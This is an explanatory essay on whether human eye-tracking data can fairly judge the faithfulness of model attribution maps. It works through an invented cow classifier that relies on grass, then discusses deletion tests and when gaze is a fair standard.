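Fixations made while searching are sometimes evidence for the answer. If the question is "Is there an umbrella?" and the answer is no, the places the viewer checked justify that answer. A gaze map doesn't distinguish these fixations from those made before a viewer finds the target. Knowing the question and the order of the fixations helps, but the usual map discards the order.

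Because of the difference in equipment, a low match with gaze doesn't show that a model used the wrong evidence, and a model can work well without dividing its attention as people do. A high match is also weaker evidence that a model's processing resembles a person's, because a map can match gaze just by covering the prominent objects.

But people and models need some of the same evidence. If the umbrella's colour is visible only on the umbrella, any person or model that reads it from the picture must use that region, so people's gaze will usually include it. The masking check in VQA-MHUG, in which new viewers answered almost as well when they saw only the regions earlier viewers had looked at, supports this for people. If a model names the right colour when the umbrella is covered, it has probably guessed or used something else, such as a reflection in a shop window.

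The argument is also weaker for systems that must process an image in sequence. If a program can process only a few sharp crops of a large image, human gaze could help choose the next crop, because human vision has a similar limit.

### A classifier that recognises cows by the grass

In an invented example, researchers use gaze to judge explanations of a classifier that labels farm animals. Nearly all the cows in its training pictures stood on grass. The classifier gives the label "cow" a score of 0.95 for a photograph of a cow in a meadow, but mainly because of the grass. One method produces a faithful map by covering one region at a time and recording how far the score falls. Another method ignores the classifier and always draws a blob near the centre of the picture.

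| Region | Share of people's gaze (rank) | Fall in score when covered (rank) | Central map (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow's head | 0.45 (1) | 0.01 (5) | 0.30 (2) |
| Cow's body | 0.30 (2) | 0.03 (4) | 0.40 (1) |
| Grass in front | 0.12 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.15 (3) |
| Grass at the side | 0.08 (4) | 0.30 (2) | 0.10 (4) |
| Sky | 0.05 (5) | 0.06 (3) | 0.05 (5) |

For the faithful map, the squared rank differences add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 32, so its rank correlation with gaze is 1 − 6 × 32/120 = −0.6. For the central map, the sum is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. Anyone who chose the explanation method by its agreement with gaze would pick the central map and conclude that the classifier recognises cows. They might notice the mistake only when the classifier fails on a cow on a beach.

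A deletion test gives the opposite ranking. If the effects of covering several regions add up, covering both areas of grass lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.20, while covering the whole cow lowers it only to 0.91. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. In a real classifier, either area of grass might be enough by itself to keep the score high. Covering one at a time would then barely change the score, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. She should also cover regions together.

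Now suppose the developers retrain the classifier on cows in stables, streets and deserts, and covering the five regions in the table's order then lowers its score by 0.50, 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The faithful map's correlation with gaze rises from −0.6 to 1, while the central map's stays at 0.9. The developers can therefore detect both the shortcut and its repair by comparing gaze with the faithful map, but not with the central map.

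The gaze column is the same for both classifiers because the people who looked at the photograph knew nothing about either. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want to exclude human judgement and labels from tests of faithfulness. They add that an explanation also has to work when the model is wrong. If the classifier labels an empty meadow "cow", a faithful map should highlight the grass, but people's gaze can't show what evidence led to that label.

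Eberle and colleagues draw the line less strictly, calling gaze a promising way to evaluate faithfulness. Morger and colleagues, including one of the same researchers, use gaze to test whether models process language as people do, and stress that a high correlation doesn't establish faithfulness. An explanation is supposed to reveal which evidence a model relies on. Defending gaze as a test of faithfulness for models already known to rely on the evidence people look at therefore assumes the answer.

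### When gaze is a fair standard

Gaze has advantages over other human references. Eye movements show where a person looked as she worked, whereas someone who marks evidence after answering has to reconstruct her reasons and may mark what sounds convincing. Hayhoe points out that eye movements follow visual and cognitive processes on a finer time scale than people's own reports can, and that people making tea look at almost nothing irrelevant to the job. They look at the tap as they fill the kettle and at the spout as they pour. But she warns that when a task demands little, where people look may not matter much. She adds that researchers disagree on how much gaze depends on goals and how much on striking features of the scene, and that studies using pictures on a monitor may be a poor guide to gaze in the real world.

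The case for gaze is strongest when the aim is to model human cognition. The effects of difficulty, blurred vision and searching are then part of what the model should explain, rather than a nuisance. The comparison is fair if the model predicts eye movements, has the same text and task as the readers, and outperforms baselines based on word length and randomly placed fixations. A language model without a simulated eye can still be tested this way, but a poor fit may only mean that it has no way to turn its processing into fixations.

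An attribution map has to be faithful to the model before it can help find shortcuts. Jacovi and Goldberg think no method is likely to be faithful everywhere, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. So a researcher who wants to compare a bird classifier's maps with gaze should first run deletion tests on that classifier, using similar pictures. The gaze should come from people who did the same task and answered correctly. A mismatch between the maps and gaze only suggests a shortcut, so the researcher still has to change the background and see whether the classifier's label changes.

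In the cow example, an outline of the cow would have worked as well as gaze data and cost less. Gaze is more useful when nobody can easily list the relevant regions beforehand, such as when a specialist reads an unusual X-ray. But the specialist will also look at healthy areas to rule out disease, so it would help to record several specialists and ask them about the places they looked at longest.

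Using gaze to decide what a model *should* rely on requires the most evidence. People should answer correctly when shown only the regions they looked at, and fail when only those regions are hidden. Otherwise the model could have equally good evidence elsewhere, such as the orange surface of the clay tennis court. Using gaze as training data also requires the controls with wrong maps, because accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to where people looked.
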